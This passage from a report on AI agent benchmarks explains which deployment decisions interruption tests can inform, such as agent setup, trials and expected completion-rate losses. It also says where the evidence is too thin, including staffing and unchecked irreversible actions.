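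### Decisions that the evidence can inform

The tests are most useful for deciding how to set up an agent. If a developer compares one long conversation with separate sessions, using the same model and tasks, the simulation only has to preserve the difference in performance between the two setups. That is easier than predicting how many audits the agent will complete in a real firm. The tests can also show where a person should check the work, for example whenever a correction has to pass from one task to another.

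Simulations can also help a company choose which agents to trial. An agent that often ignores late messages or never returns to suspended work is a poor candidate for a job where both are common. A company with recorded sessions can also replay its own work with different agents. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 12 of the 16 programmers concluded after replaying their work with three agents that a smaller, cheaper model would have been enough for their session. They saw at most three turns from each agent, so this is a good reason to run a longer trial before switching.

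The benchmarks don't provide enough information to estimate how much interruptions would lower an agent's overall completion rate at a company. Suppose an interruption lowers the completion rate by 11.5 percentage points, the average loss in Switch-SWE, and that this figure applies to the company's own work. The overall rate then falls by about 0.6 points if 5% of jobs involve such an interruption (0.05 × 11.5), and by 9.2 points if 80% do. The company has to measure that share itself, as well as the cost of each failure.

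The evidence is too thin to support decisions about how many people to employ, or about whether to let an agent make payments or other irreversible changes without a check. Those decisions depend on how often rare, expensive mistakes happen, and a benchmark of 50 or 100 working days may not include any.
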